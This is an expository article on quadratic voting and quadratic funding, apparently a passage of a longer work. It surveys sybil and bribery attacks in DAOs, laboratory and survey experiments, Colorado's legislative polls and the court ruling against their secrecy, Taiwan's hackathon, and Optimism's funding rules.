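Bribery gives a rich person the same discount as collusion, and she doesn't need to find people who share her goals. Buying 1,001 votes herself would cost more than $1 million. Paying 1,001 people $2 each, $1 to buy a vote and $1 for their trouble, would cost only $2,002.

*Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines this danger in *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), whose members vote on proposals that software on a blockchain then carries out. Members usually get one vote for each digital token they own. In the quadratic version, someone with n tokens gets √n votes. One person with 10,000 tokens therefore has 100 votes, while a hundred people with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes between them. Fábrega and colleagues argue that large blocs can avoid the quadratic penalty in this way, so a rule meant to spread power may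 concentrate it. They don't measure the size of this effect.

They also argue that a briber has to reach more people when ownership is widely spread. In ordinary elections with secret ballots, bribing many voters is difficult and illegal, and the briber can't easily check how they voted. But in a DAO, a program can check the votes and pay for them automatically, and markets for such votes already exist. Spreading power among many small holders therefore gives less protection in a DAO than in an ordinary election.

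### When anyone can open another account

On many blockchains, people can open as many accounts as they like without showing who they are, so a voter can split tokens among several accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026) shows that fees can make this attack more expensive but can't restore the quadratic penalty. Supporters of quadratic voting have hoped that fees would prevent the splitting.

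In their model, an attacker has *a* tokens and pays *p* once to prepare the attack. For each account, she pays *s* to move tokens into it and *v* to vote from it. An account with *w* tokens left gets √*w* votes. Splitting the tokens evenly between accounts gives her the most votes, because an extra token adds more votes to a small account than to a large one.

Suppose she has 100 tokens, no preparation cost and a total cost of 1 per account. With n accounts, each has 100/n − 1 tokens left, so she has

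n√(100/n − 1) = √(n(100 − n))

votes in total. This is largest when n is 50. She spends half her tokens on fees and votes with one token from each account, which gives her 50 votes instead of about 10. With 200 tokens, she would have 100 votes instead of about 14. For large holdings, the most votes she can get is approximately

V* = (a − p)/(2√(v + s)).

Once she has paid the preparation cost, doubling her tokens therefore doubles her votes, as it would if each token carried one vote. If the cost per account rises to 2, she gets 35 votes from 100 tokens and 71 from 200, so her votes still grow linearly.

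Changing the formula for converting tokens into votes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an account with m tokens gets f(m) votes, where f(m) > 0. An attacker can split her tokens among accounts holding m each and get f(m) votes from every account, so her total grows at least in proportion to her tokens. Bennett and colleagues proved that this holds for every such rule, even with fixed costs, fees per account and a minimum balance. For the rules people propose to restrain large holders, they proved that the most votes an attacker can get approaches a linear function of her tokens as her holdings grow.

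They then replayed 50 real proposals, the ten most recent finalised ones in each of five DAOs as of April 2026. They calculated how much money an attacker would have needed to match all the votes cast, using token prices and fees from the time of each proposal. The table gives the average for each DAO.

| Organisation | One vote per token | Quadratic voting with split accounts | Reduction in cost |
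|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

Bennett and colleagues call the last column an "amplification factor", but it compares costs rather than votes. Part of the reduction in cost comes from the square root itself, which gives honest large holders fewer votes, so the attacker has fewer to match. On Uniswap, splitting the $74,900 across many accounts gave the attacker about 259 times as many votes as keeping it in one account.

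These attacks are hypothetical. The replay assumes that accounts are anonymous, that honest holders don't split their tokens, and that nobody turns out to oppose the attacker. If everyone split their tokens in the best way, votes would again be proportional to holdings and the attacker would lose her advantage. But an honest holder would have to spend half her tokens on fees to do this, so she probably wouldn't. The rule also differs from quadratic voting as Lalley and Weyl designed it, because people keep the tokens they vote with. Someone who owns many tokens can therefore cast a large vote without giving up much to influence the result.

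### Checking who the voters are

Giving each person only one account prevents the sybil attack. Public authorities can do this with electoral registers. Online, *proof-of-personhood* systems try to issue one credential per person. Worldcoin uses biometrics, BrightID uses social connections, and Gitcoin Passport combines several identity checks.

Bennett and colleagues describe three difficulties with identity checks. People may have to give up privacy, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers may collect or buy credentials. If credentials sold for $20 each, a thousand would cost $20,000, far less than a treasury of several million dollars. Identity checks deter an attacker only if the credentials she needs cost more than she expects to gain. They also don't stop real people from colluding, so Kim and Lou could still trade votes.

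Organisations that don't want to identify their members can make attacks slower or more expensive. A refundable deposit ties up an attacker's money, but only temporarily. Counting only tokens that people have held for months stops hasty attacks but not those planned months ahead. A fee that rose with each account a person opened could work, but organisers would need to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

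Bennett and colleagues therefore recommend combining quadratic voting with other rules. A proposal might also have to pass a vote in which every token counts equally. The attacker would then need as many tokens as she does now, but large holders could block proposals that the quadratic vote approved. Organisers could instead require a minimum number of verified people to vote yes, but this would bring back some of the costs of checking identities.

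### Hiding how people voted

Secret ballots make collusion harder because people can't check whether others have kept their promises. If Lou can't prove to Kim that he put 50 credits on her project, she has good reason to suspect that he didn't. Georgescu and colleagues consider ballot secrecy the main defence, and point to cryptographic systems that let voters check the count without being able to show anyone how they voted.

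Such systems are harder to build when votes have different weights. Fábrega and colleagues describe combining them with voting by token holdings as an open problem. Snapshot, a popular voting platform for DAOs, can hide votes while the poll is open but reveals them afterwards, so a briber can wait until then to pay.

Published totals can also reveal individual votes. Suppose three people have 1, 2 and 4 votes and must each cast them all the same way. If the yes total is 5, the people with 1 and 4 votes voted yes and the person with 2 voted no. *B-Privacy* (2025) reports that attacks using published totals exposed votes in a variety of DAOs. It also models a briber who must rely on the total because voters can't prove how they voted. Organisers could publish less precise totals, but voters would know less about the result.

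Ballot secrecy doesn't stop someone from colluding with herself through four accounts, because she already knows how she voted from each. It also doesn't stop relatives or close friends who trust one another enough to collude without proof of how each voted.

### Giving less weight to voters who agree

Organisers could instead give less weight to accounts that usually vote alike, as some funding programmes have done. If they treated four accounts with 4 credits each as a single voter with 16, the accounts would have 4 votes in total instead of 8, and their owner would gain nothing by splitting the credits.

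But four real people who independently support a clinic would also lose half their votes. This is a serious drawback when the purpose of counting intensity is to help minorities with a shared interest. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) describes a similar tension between building communities and deterring collusion. Fábrega and colleagues sort voters into blocs by their voting records to measure how concentrated power is, but their method can't show whether people planned to vote alike. Colluders could also hide by voting differently on issues that don't matter to them. And organisers can compare voting records only if they can see how each account voted, which conflicts with a fully secret ballot.

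### A rule that punishes extra accounts

A better voting rule might remove the reason to open extra accounts. In *An Efficient and Sybil Attack Resistant Voting Mechanism*, Lenzi (2024) proposes a rule that converts the deposits voters put on each option into votes. The option with the most votes wins, and voters get back an amount that depends on their deposits and the result. Each additional account raises everyone's required deposit per vote by half. Lenzi argues that a person who opens a second account therefore loses more than she gains, so she does best to vote once.

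The proofs are only sketches. They assume that voters don't mind risk, don't form coalitions and hold a restricted set of beliefs about how their votes affect the result.

The penalty depends on those beliefs. When an extra account makes votes more expensive, everyone's vote total shrinks in the same proportion. Under Lenzi's formulas, the same deposits then produce the same winner and the same refunds as at the lower price. The higher price therefore deters an attacker only if she thinks each vote still has the same chance of changing the result. The penalty disappears if she realises that each remaining vote is now more likely to do so.

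## Do people vote as the theory predicts?

The theory of quadratic voting predicts how many votes each person will buy, given how much she cares about the result. Goeree and Zhang (2016), in *One Man, One Bid*, tested this in a laboratory, where they could set how much each participant had at stake. They recruited 250 people at two universities in Zurich and put them in 30 groups of three or eleven. In every round, a group chose between A and B. A computer assigned each person a random favourite and a stake, which was 10 points three times in four and 70 points otherwise. She gained that many points if her favourite won and lost them if it didn't, and the researchers exchanged points for money at the end.

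For 20 rounds, each group chose once by majority vote and once by quadratic voting. People could buy up to 10 votes, and each got a refund equal to the average of what the others paid. The group then decided by majority vote which system to use for another 20 rounds.

Some groups of eleven paid a low price, v²/3 points for v votes. In theory, each vote in these groups raised a person's chance of winning by about 3.3 percentage points. Winning instead of losing was worth 20 points to someone with a low stake, so a vote was worth about 0.67 points to them and their best purchase was 1 vote. For someone with a high stake, winning was worth 140 points, a vote was worth about 4.67 points, and the best purchase was 7 votes. The other groups paid twice as much per vote, and the best purchases were 1 vote for a low stake and 5 for a high stake.

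The table covers the last 20 rounds. A score of 100 means always choosing the efficient outcome, 0 is the average score from tossing a coin, and −100 means always choosing the other outcome.

| Groups | Majority rule, calculated | Quadratic voting, observed | Groups that chose quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, high price | 78.6 | 93.0 | 4 of 10 |
| 11 people, low price | 71.0 | 84.8 | 9 of 10 |
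| 11 people, high price | 71.2 | 89.1 | 9 of 10 |

The scores come from the groups that chose quadratic voting. Goeree and Zhang calculated the majority-rule scores by assuming that everyone in the same groups voted for her favourite, which is the most favourable assumption for majority rule. Quadratic voting improved most on majority rule when the majority favoured the inefficient outcome. In those rounds, majority rule scores −100 and quadratic voting scored between 43 and 55, so quadratic voting often produced the efficient outcome but also often failed to.

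In groups of three, people's vote purchases varied less with their stakes than the theory predicts. Those with low stakes bought 1.6 votes on average instead of the predicted 1, while those with stakes seven times as high bought 4.4 instead of 5. Low-stakes voters also bought more when votes were cheaper, although their best purchase was still 1. Goeree and Zhang infer that people thought mainly about how much they were spending and little about their chance of changing the result. A statistical model in which people make random mistakes and overestimate that chance fits the purchases quite well.

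Low-stakes voters earned more under quadratic voting than they would have under majority rule in all three kinds of group. High-stakes voters earned more only in the groups of three and earned less in the groups of eleven that paid the high price, although in theory almost everyone should have gained. Most groups of three preferred majority rule despite their higher earnings under quadratic voting, and some participants complained that others could buy no votes and still collect a refund.

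### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) used issues on which people already had opinions. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them to vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state's November ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities, teachers' tenure, and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Respondents also divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them.

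Half the respondents then used storable votes, with one bonus vote to add to any proposition. The other half used a simplified form of quadratic voting. They could cast one vote on each of the four propositions, 1.2 on each of three, 1.5 on each of two, or 2 on a single one. Under the exact quadratic rule, four credits would give nearly the same weights (1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2). To give people a reason to take the vote seriously, Casella and Sanchez promised $250 to an organisation supporting any proposition that passed.

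In the storable-votes group, 74 per cent used the bonus vote on the proposition to which they had given the most points. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent put all their votes on one proposition, although only 24 per cent should have done so under the theory, given the points they had assigned. People did express their priorities, but many concentrated their votes more than the theory predicts.

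Neither system changed any of the four results. The immigration proposal came closest, losing by 136 votes to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. The evidence that these systems help minorities therefore comes from simulations. Casella and Sanchez created 10,000 electorates for each system by drawing respondents at random from their samples, so the same person could appear several times in one electorate.

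To compare the two systems directly, they pooled the samples and averaged the results over three assumptions about voters: that people vote according to a statistical model of the real ballots, that people vote optimally, and that people vote optimally half the time and randomly otherwise. The scores use the same scale as before.

| | Majority rule | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|
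| Average score | 89 | 94 | 97 |
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one proposition | None | 18% | 34% |
| Share of those electorates in which total value fell | – | 14% | 13% |

Minorities won more often under quadratic voting, but the gain in total value was usually small. The differences in average score were not statistically significant. Results were worse when Casella and Sanchez used people's actual ballots instead of modelled ones. With actual ballots, total value fell in 36 per cent of the electorates where a minority won under quadratic voting, and in 28 per cent of those where a minority won under storable votes.

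The method of measuring total value also favours both systems. Giving everyone 100 points assumes that everyone has the same total stake, so the study couldn't detect the harm that equal budgets do to people like Hal, who have more at stake on every issue.

### Measuring intensity in a survey

Other researchers use quadratic voting only to find out what people think. Most surveys use *Likert scales*, on which people answer each question separately with a choice such as "strongly agree" or "somewhat against", so they can claim to feel strongly about everything.

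Evidence that quadratic voting measures intensity well in a survey doesn't show that it leads to good decisions. Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic voting in the wild*, write that if the theory is valid, survey respondents should have strong incentives to tell the truth. But the theory is about people who want to change a result. When no decision depends on the answers, respondents have neither that incentive nor a reason to be strategic. In a real vote with credits, a voter can gain by shifting votes towards the issues she expects to be closest. A survey in which people report their priorities honestly can't show whether they would also do so in a real vote.

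Quadratic voting has done fairly well as a survey tool. In February 2016, Quarfoot and colleagues asked registered American voters about ten policies, including gun background checks and a ban on abortion. They randomly assigned people to use a seven-point Likert scale (1,095 completed it), quadratic voting with 100 credits (1,048), or both methods, one after the other (1,055).

People using credits revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once on the Likert scale. They also gave fewer extreme answers. Among those who completed both surveys, 13.1 per cent chose the strongest Likert answer on at least eight policies, but only 7.2 per cent cast three or more votes on that many. The budget didn't force this difference, since three votes on all ten policies would have used only 90 credits.

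Quarfoot and colleagues also asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. Of those who gave a policy the strongest support on the Likert scale, 42.3 per cent ticked the box for more information. The share was almost the same among people who cast at least three quadratic votes in favour, but within that group it was lower for those who cast exactly three and higher for those who cast more. Quadratic voting seems to separate committed supporters from people who merely say they care a lot. But ticking a box takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of what people would do.

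Cavaillé and colleagues used more demanding tests. In October 2018, they surveyed 3,551 Americans, randomly assigning each to a Likert scale, a Likert scale plus a question about each issue's personal importance, or quadratic voting. Respondents then decided how much of a $100 lottery prize they would donate, if they won, to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them were given the chance to write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage. They could also reduce a gift to a stranger after learning that he had supported both immigration and gun rights, a combination few respondents shared.

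Quadratic votes were more closely related to donations than plain Likert answers were, and the difference was statistically significant for both issues. The later tasks showed the same pattern, but they had fewer participants, so the estimates were less precise. Adding the importance question didn't produce a statistically significant improvement on any of the six measures. This version had 23 possible answers, slightly more than quadratic voting, so a finer scale alone doesn't explain why quadratic voting did better.

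However, Cavaillé and colleagues measured how much behaviour differed between the two ends of each scale. Many people choose the strongest Likert answer, while few cast seven quadratic votes on one issue. The result therefore shows that quadratic voting works well for finding the few people who care most, but it may predict everyone else's behaviour less well.

Designers of websites and apps face a similar problem when they choose which features to build. Research in human–computer interaction, such as *i can show what i really like*, has therefore compared quadratic voting with Likert scales for choosing among options when resources are limited. The Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) argues that adding points to a Likert scale doesn't help, because respondents still don't have to weigh options against each other.

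The budget makes a survey slightly harder to complete. In Quarfoot and colleagues' study, people using quadratic voting took 132 seconds on average and rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, while people using the Likert scale took 102 seconds and rated it 8.5. Some complained that the limit stopped them from saying what they really felt. Completion rates were similar in that study (65 and 68 per cent), but in Cavaillé and colleagues' study 6 per cent of people dropped out of the quadratic survey, compared with 1 per cent for the others.

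People also seem reluctant to leave credits unspent. Quarfoot and colleagues found surprisingly few zero-vote answers, and suspect that some respondents used up their last credits on policies they had no opinion about. A single vote may therefore be only weak evidence that a respondent has a preference.

### Why would anyone buy votes in a large election?

In all these studies, people took part because researchers had recruited them. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, ask who would turn out in a large election and how many votes they would buy. If a voter would gain $10,000 from changing the result and has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, an ordinary vote is worth one cent to her, too little to justify the trouble of casting it. The real chance can be even smaller, and they cite an estimate of one in 60 million for the 2008 American presidential election.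 The chance was more than a hundred times higher in some states than in others, but turnout differed far less. They conclude that people vote mainly for other reasons, such as civic duty, guilt, or wanting to tell others that they voted.

Under quadratic voting, the same voter should buy 0.005 votes for 0.0025 cents. Few people would work this out, and she might well round up and spend a dollar on one vote. Her neighbour, who has only $100 at stake and should buy a hundredth as many votes, might do the same. If most people bought one vote each, quadratic voting would work much like majority rule.

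Even a small number of such voters could decide the result. A thousand people who buy one vote each have twice as many votes as 100,000 people who buy 0.005 each. As the lead grows, voters who do calculate their chances will buy even fewer votes, because an extra vote is less likely to change the result.

Kaplow and Kominers also show that low turnout does no harm if people's reasons for voting are unrelated to what they want, because those who vote are still representative. If the two are related, any result is possible. A church or a union might persuade its members that they have a duty to vote and to buy several votes each. This would have an effect similar to collusion, but members acting out of loyalty wouldn't be tempted to break the agreement. Kaplow and Kominers don't consider this a reason to prefer majority rule, because the same motives affect who votes under majority rule.

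Weyl argues in response that voters who overestimate their chances of changing the result deter extremists better. In the earlier example, an extremist could overturn a lead of about 10 votes for about $100. If everyone bought ten times as many votes out of duty or overconfidence, the lead would be 100 votes and overturning it would cost about $10,000, which no one who stood to lose only $100 would pay.

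But this helps only if people who care more still buy more votes. Suppose 6,000 voters would gain 1 each from a proposal and 4,000 would lose 2 each. Rejection is efficient, but if everyone buys one vote, the proposal passes by 2,000 votes. A single extremist would have to spend about $4 million to overturn that lead. The extra votes would make it as hard for the minority to overturn this bad decision as for an extremist to overturn a good one.

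Goeree and Zhang's experiment is the best evidence on this dispute, because participants paid for votes and had money at stake. The results partly support both sides. Participants misjudged their chances, as Kaplow and Kominers would expect, but those who cared more still bought more votes.

If people in a large election behaved like the groups of three, a minority with seven times as much at stake per person would win unless the majority outnumbered it by more than 2.7 to 1. It should win at any ratio up to 7 to 1, and under majority rule it would always lose. Quadratic voting would therefore still make mistakes, but fewer than majority rule. This is a large extrapolation, though, because people have a reason to think about how many votes to buy when each one adds several percentage points to their chance of winning, but not when it adds one in a million.

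Kaplow and Kominers' objection is weaker when people vote with credits. Someone who has turned out has a budget to spend, so she doesn't need to decide whether another vote is worth a fraction of a cent. Her chances of changing each result matter only if she considers them when dividing her credits. Casella and Sanchez showed respondents the results of an earlier poll on the four propositions and let them change their answers. Very few did, perhaps because too little was at stake to justify the effort. But if voters in real elections also ignored the polls, they would divide their credits according to what they cared about, and their ballots would be more honest than the theory predicts.

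## What happened when legislatures and organisations used quadratic voting?

In spring 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives tried quadratic voting on decisions they had the power to make, whereas the Californians in Casella and Sanchez's study voted on real propositions they had no power to pass. Each year the state's budget writers leave some money for programmes that lawmakers propose in separate bills. According to The Colorado Sun (2019), they had left $40 million that year, while more than 100 waiting bills would have cost over $120 million.

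Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, had tried a simpler system in 2018. Each House Democrat got 15 votes to give to 15 bills, but Hansen said this produced a "big blob" of bills with similar totals. A friend then put him in touch with Glen Weyl. Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive* reports that the 41 Democrats received 100 credits each to spend on 107 bills. Nobody spent all their credits on one bill, and many members cast a few votes on each of many bills. A bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin.

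The ranking was only advisory. Party leaders reconciled it with a list from the Senate and found money for more than 40 bills, partly by trimming the cost of lower priorities. They also rescued some that had ranked low, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their credits because those bills would go ahead anyway. The theory predicts this, since an extra vote is worth little to someone who thinks the result is settled. The ranking was therefore not a reliable list of what members cared about most.

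Senate Democrats also considered quadratic voting, but worried about computer glitches and ranked their favourite bills instead. Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart in the Senate, found ranking "more straightforward" and thought it led to a similar outcome. Comparing the two chambers' lists isn't a fair test of the voting methods. House members mostly chose bills that had started in the House, possibly because they didn't know the Senate's bills well, so the lists could have differed even under the same voting rule.

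### Secret ballots and public business

The experiment became routine. Colorado Politics' *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (2021) reports that by 2021 Democrats in both chambers were using quadratic voting, again with 100 credits each. They had over 80 bills to consider and $50 million to spend, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, a foundation that Weyl helped to launch and that ran the polls. Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022.

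The polls were anonymous, and party leaders at first kept even the totals private. In *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), an investigation by the public radio station KUNC, Senator Kerry Donovan blamed the poll for killing her bill to spend $3 million a year on investigating wildfires. The bill had passed the Senate unanimously but never got another hearing in the House. Hansen had hoped that anonymity would reveal what members wanted without peer pressure, but Donovan said that lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed lawmakers just before it.

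Leaders disagreed about how much the ranking mattered. Senate President Steve Fenberg called the 2023 poll, which covered 140 bills, "just a data point", according to KUNC's *Secret survey results reveal top bills at state Capitol* (2023). Hansen had said in 2022 that leaders generally scheduled high-ranking bills for earlier votes, which gave those bills a better chance of passing. If he was right, a low ranking could stop a bill even though the poll wasn't binding, because a bill can die if the session ends before it comes to a vote.

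A conservative group and a Colorado resident sued. In Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024), Judge David Goldberg ruled that the anonymous polls violated the state's open meetings law, which bans secret ballots on policy. He called quadratic voting itself useful and lawful, provided the public could see how each lawmaker voted.

Publishing lawmakers' ballots removes what Georgescu and colleagues consider the main defence against collusion, and it helps lawmakers who trade votes to enforce their deals. But lawmakers act for their constituents, and Goldberg argued that a lawmaker's rankings could reveal "trading relationships" that the public has a right to know about.

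Colorado Democrats replaced quadratic voting with a simpler survey in April 2024, when an estimated 320 bills were competing for $25 million, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats are eliminating secrecy from a survey* (2024). Lawmakers picked a limited number of bills in three categories, and the party published their names and choices. Among Senate Democrats, five bills tied for first place in the category for bills costing more than $200,000, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). The tie looks like the problem Hansen had in 2018. It is only weak evidence that quadratic ballots separate priorities better, because the bills and many of the circumstances had changed.

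KUNC also reports that bills near the top of these surveys usually pass more often than those near the bottom. Exceptions include a bill for an "In God We Trust" licence plate, which became law in 2023 despite ranking last among Democrats' priorities. The pattern doesn't show how much influence the surveys had, since popular bills would be more likely to pass even without the surveys.

### Government agencies and a hackathon

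Colorado's executive branch used quadratic voting with more discussion beforehand. In 2020, working groups from several agencies practised by voting on their favourite local sports teams. They then debated proposed goals for the coming year and voted on them using spreadsheets. A task force of ten public and private agencies used the method on 19 proposals for behavioural health and found strong support for creating a new state agency, which the governor endorsed. In other cases his office didn't adopt the results, which disappointed some participants.

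Taiwan's government has used quadratic voting with far more people in its Presidential Hackathon, an annual contest in which teams propose ways to solve public problems with data and technology. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister and a board member of RadicalxChange, introduced quadratic voting as the competition became fiercer. More than 10,000 people voted online in 2020, according to Taiwan Today (2020). The next year, Taiwan's Presidential Office counted almost 12,000 voters and 164 domestic proposals, five of which won.

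Public votes were only one part of the contest. Tang says a panel meeting in person also used quadratic voting. In a later round, teams could earn a 10 per cent bonus by working on a problem that citizens had suggested. PDIS's *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together*, a page from a Taiwanese government innovation office, says a point or two, or even tenths of a point, often decided which teams advanced. The bonus could therefore outweigh small differences in support. Thousands of people were willing to use the system, but we can't tell from the turnout whether a simpler ballot would have chosen other winners.

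### Four ways to divide the same money

Optimism, the blockchain organisation that rewards projects for past work, changed its voting rule repeatedly, and its rules are easier to compare. Its first four rounds distributed over $100 million, according to *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025). Optimism selects its voters, called *badgeholders*, for their reputation and gives them equal voting power. Their votes determine how much money each project gets, so, unlike Colorado's polls, they have direct consequences.

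Suppose five badgeholders each divide 100 tokens among four projects.

| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet | 64 | 64 | 49 | 64 | 0 | 241 | 31 |
| Tutorial | 16 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Archive | 16 | 16 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 57 | 13 |
| Podcast | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 109 | 15 |

**Round 1** used quadratic voting. If voter i gives project p an amount xᵢₚ, the project's share of the money is

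Σᵢ√xᵢₚ / ΣₚΣᵢ√xᵢₚ.

The square roots add up to 78 here, so the wallet gets 31/78 of the money, or 39.7 per cent.

Round 2 used the mean, which is the same formula without the square roots. The wallet gets 241 of the 500 tokens, or 48.2 per cent.

**Round 3** used the median among voters who gave a project anything. The medians are 64 for the wallet, 20.5 for the tutorial, 16 for the archive and 4 for the podcast. A project also had to meet a *quorum*, which required a minimum amount of support and a minimum number of backers. Suppose the minimums are 5 per cent of the money and three voters. The podcast has four backers, but its median is 3.8 per cent of the total, so it gets nothing and the other projects divide its share.

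**Round 4** used a median with an upper limit on each project's funding. Briman and colleagues' formula for this round counts voters who gave nothing, so the medians become 64, 16, 16 and 4. If the limit is 40 per cent and the minimum is again 5 per cent, the wallet is 24 points over the limit. The formula divides this excess among all four projects in proportion to their medians, so the wallet gets part of it back and ends up above the limit, at 55.4 per cent. The podcast rises to only 4.96 per cent and drops out because it is just below the minimum. If the excess went only to the other three projects, the wallet would get 40 per cent and the podcast would stay in with 6.7 per cent.

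| Rule | Wallet | Tutorial | Archive | Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, quadratic | 39.7% | 24.4% | 16.7% | 19.2% |
| Round 2, mean | 48.2% | 18.6% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| Round 3, median with quorum | 63.7% | 20.4% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Round 4, capped median | 58.2% | 20.9% | 20.9% | 0% |

The podcast gets about a fifth of the money under the first two rules, mostly because of Voter 5. Under the median rules, her 100 tokens have no more effect than 4 would. Optimism went from a rule that counts strength of preference to rules that mostly ignore it. The change may suit its purpose, because badgeholders are supposed to judge which projects were useful, and one judge's enthusiasm could be a mistake or a favour to a friend.

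Neither Briman and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues document why Optimism made each change. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have added the quorum and the caps to prevent what they call *phantom votes*, in which opponents give a project a tiny amount to lower its average or median. In the example, Voter 5 could do this in Round 3 by moving one token from the podcast to the tutorial. The tutorial's median would fall from 20.5 to 16, and its share of the money from 20.4 to 16.7 per cent.

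Counting the zeros, as the Round 4 formula does, prevents this trick. But any project that fewer than half the voters support then has a median of zero, which is a serious problem when there are hundreds of projects and nobody has time to study them all.

### What the analysis found

Briman and colleagues checked each rule against seven properties. The mean satisfies five, quadratic voting two, the capped median one and the median with quorum none, so by this list, moving from the mean to the medians made the rule worse. One of the properties is that giving a project more tokens never reduces its funding, which the tutorial example violates. The example that Briman and colleagues print for this failure doesn't follow from their formula, but the failure does occur.

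Quadratic voting loses points partly because the scoring assumes that each voter writes down the division of money she wants and judges the result by how far it is from that. If all voters write 70 and 30, quadratic voting pays about 60 and 40, which nobody wanted. But voters who understood the formula would write about 84 and 16, whose square roots are in the ratio 7 to 3, and so get the division they want.

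None of the four rules is strategy-proof. Suppose the mean rule is used to average two ballots, and one voter wants to divide the money 75 to 25 while the other wants 0 to 100. If both vote honestly, the result is 37.5 to 62.5. If the first voter writes 100 to 0 instead, the result is 50 to 50, which is closer to what she wants.

Briman and colleagues recommend a rule called *majoritarian phantoms*, which adds artificial ballots and adjusts them until the projects' medians add up to the whole budget. They cite a proof that it is strategy-proof for voters who want the result to be as close as possible to their ideal division. In the example, the medians with zeros already add up to 100, so the wallet would get 64 per cent, the tutorial and archive 16 each, and the podcast 4. Voter 5 can't gain by exaggerating, but she also has no way to show that she cares about the podcast far more than anyone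 else.

In simulations with data from Round 4, in which 108 badgeholders divided 8 million tokens among 229 projects, this rule was the hardest to manipulate by bribing or removing voters. Its other advantages over the medians were mostly small. When Briman and colleagues generated artificial ballots from a known "true" division of the money, quadratic voting and the mean came closer to that division than their preferred rule did.

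Yu and colleagues, whose work the Optimism Foundation partly funded, tentatively recommend going back to quadratic voting. They accept that two colluding voters can multiply their voting power by √2, and suggest changing the voters often so that colluders have less reason to keep their promises. They simulated 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored attacks higher the more they changed who got the money. Attacks coordinated by projects scored below 1 under quadratic voting and above 9,000 under the mean and the median.

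That gap is weak evidence of which rule would better resist the same group of attackers, because the simulations compare a near-total takeover of the vote with a much milder form of cooperation. Under the mean, each voter controls only 1/133 of the money, and by the study's own formula, a score above 9,000 is impossible unless more than a third of the voters change their ballots. In the quadratic attack, colluders only split their tokens between projects.

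### Would another rule have made better decisions?

These cases show that busy lawmakers, officials and thousands of members of the public can use quadratic ballots. It is much harder to tell whether they made better decisions as a result. Colorado's polls were advisory, and many of the favourable accounts come from Hansen and RadicalxChange, who introduced and ran the polls. Hansen himself said that Democrats would "undoubtedly" have funded many of the same bills under any procedure.

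Recounting the same ballots under a different rule would at least show which bills rose or fell because of quadratic voting. Nobody can do this for the anonymous polls in Colorado, because RadicalxChange destroyed the individual ballots after adding them up. Optimism's Round 4 ballots survive, but voters filled them in expecting a capped median. They might have divided their tokens differently if they had expected quadratic voting, so applying the quadratic formula to their ballots doesn't show what quadratic voting would have produced.

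A caucus could get better evidence by asking its members to fill in both a quadratic ballot and a simpler one before seeing either result, much as Goeree and Zhang's groups used both rules for 20 rounds. But Goeree and Zhang assigned the stakes themselves, so they knew which outcome was efficient. The caucus would learn only which bills the two rules ranked differently, and would need another way to judge which of those deserved the money.

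## How does quadratic funding work, and how has it fared?

Under *quadratic funding (QF)*, people give their own money to projects they like, and a matching fund adds more. Colorado's lawmakers and Optimism's badgeholders, by contrast, voted on how to spend money that wasn't their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed QF with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Anyone can suggest a project at any time, so nobody has to draw up a ballot in advance.

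If donor i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (Σᵢ√cᵢ)²

and the matching fund pays the difference between F and the donations. Nine donors who give $1 each get their project 9² = $81, of which $72 is matching money. One donor who gives $9 gets her project (√9)² = $9, with no match at all. If every donor gives twice as much, the project gets twice as much, but if twice as many people give the same amount, it gets four times as much.

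### Why donors give enough

Suppose nine neighbours want a park, and each gets a benefit worth 2√F dollars if the park receives F dollars of funding. An extra dollar of funding is then worth 1/√F dollars to each neighbour and 9/√F dollars to all nine. The efficient amount of funding is $81, because at that point an extra dollar is worth $1 to the group. But if the neighbours rely on ordinary donations, each considers only her own benefit. They stop giving once 1/√F falls to 1, so the park gets $1.

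Under QF, let S be the sum of the square roots of all the donations. A small extra donation from donor i raises the funding by S/√cᵢ times that amount. She stops giving when this is worth only what it costs her:

Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, so Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S,

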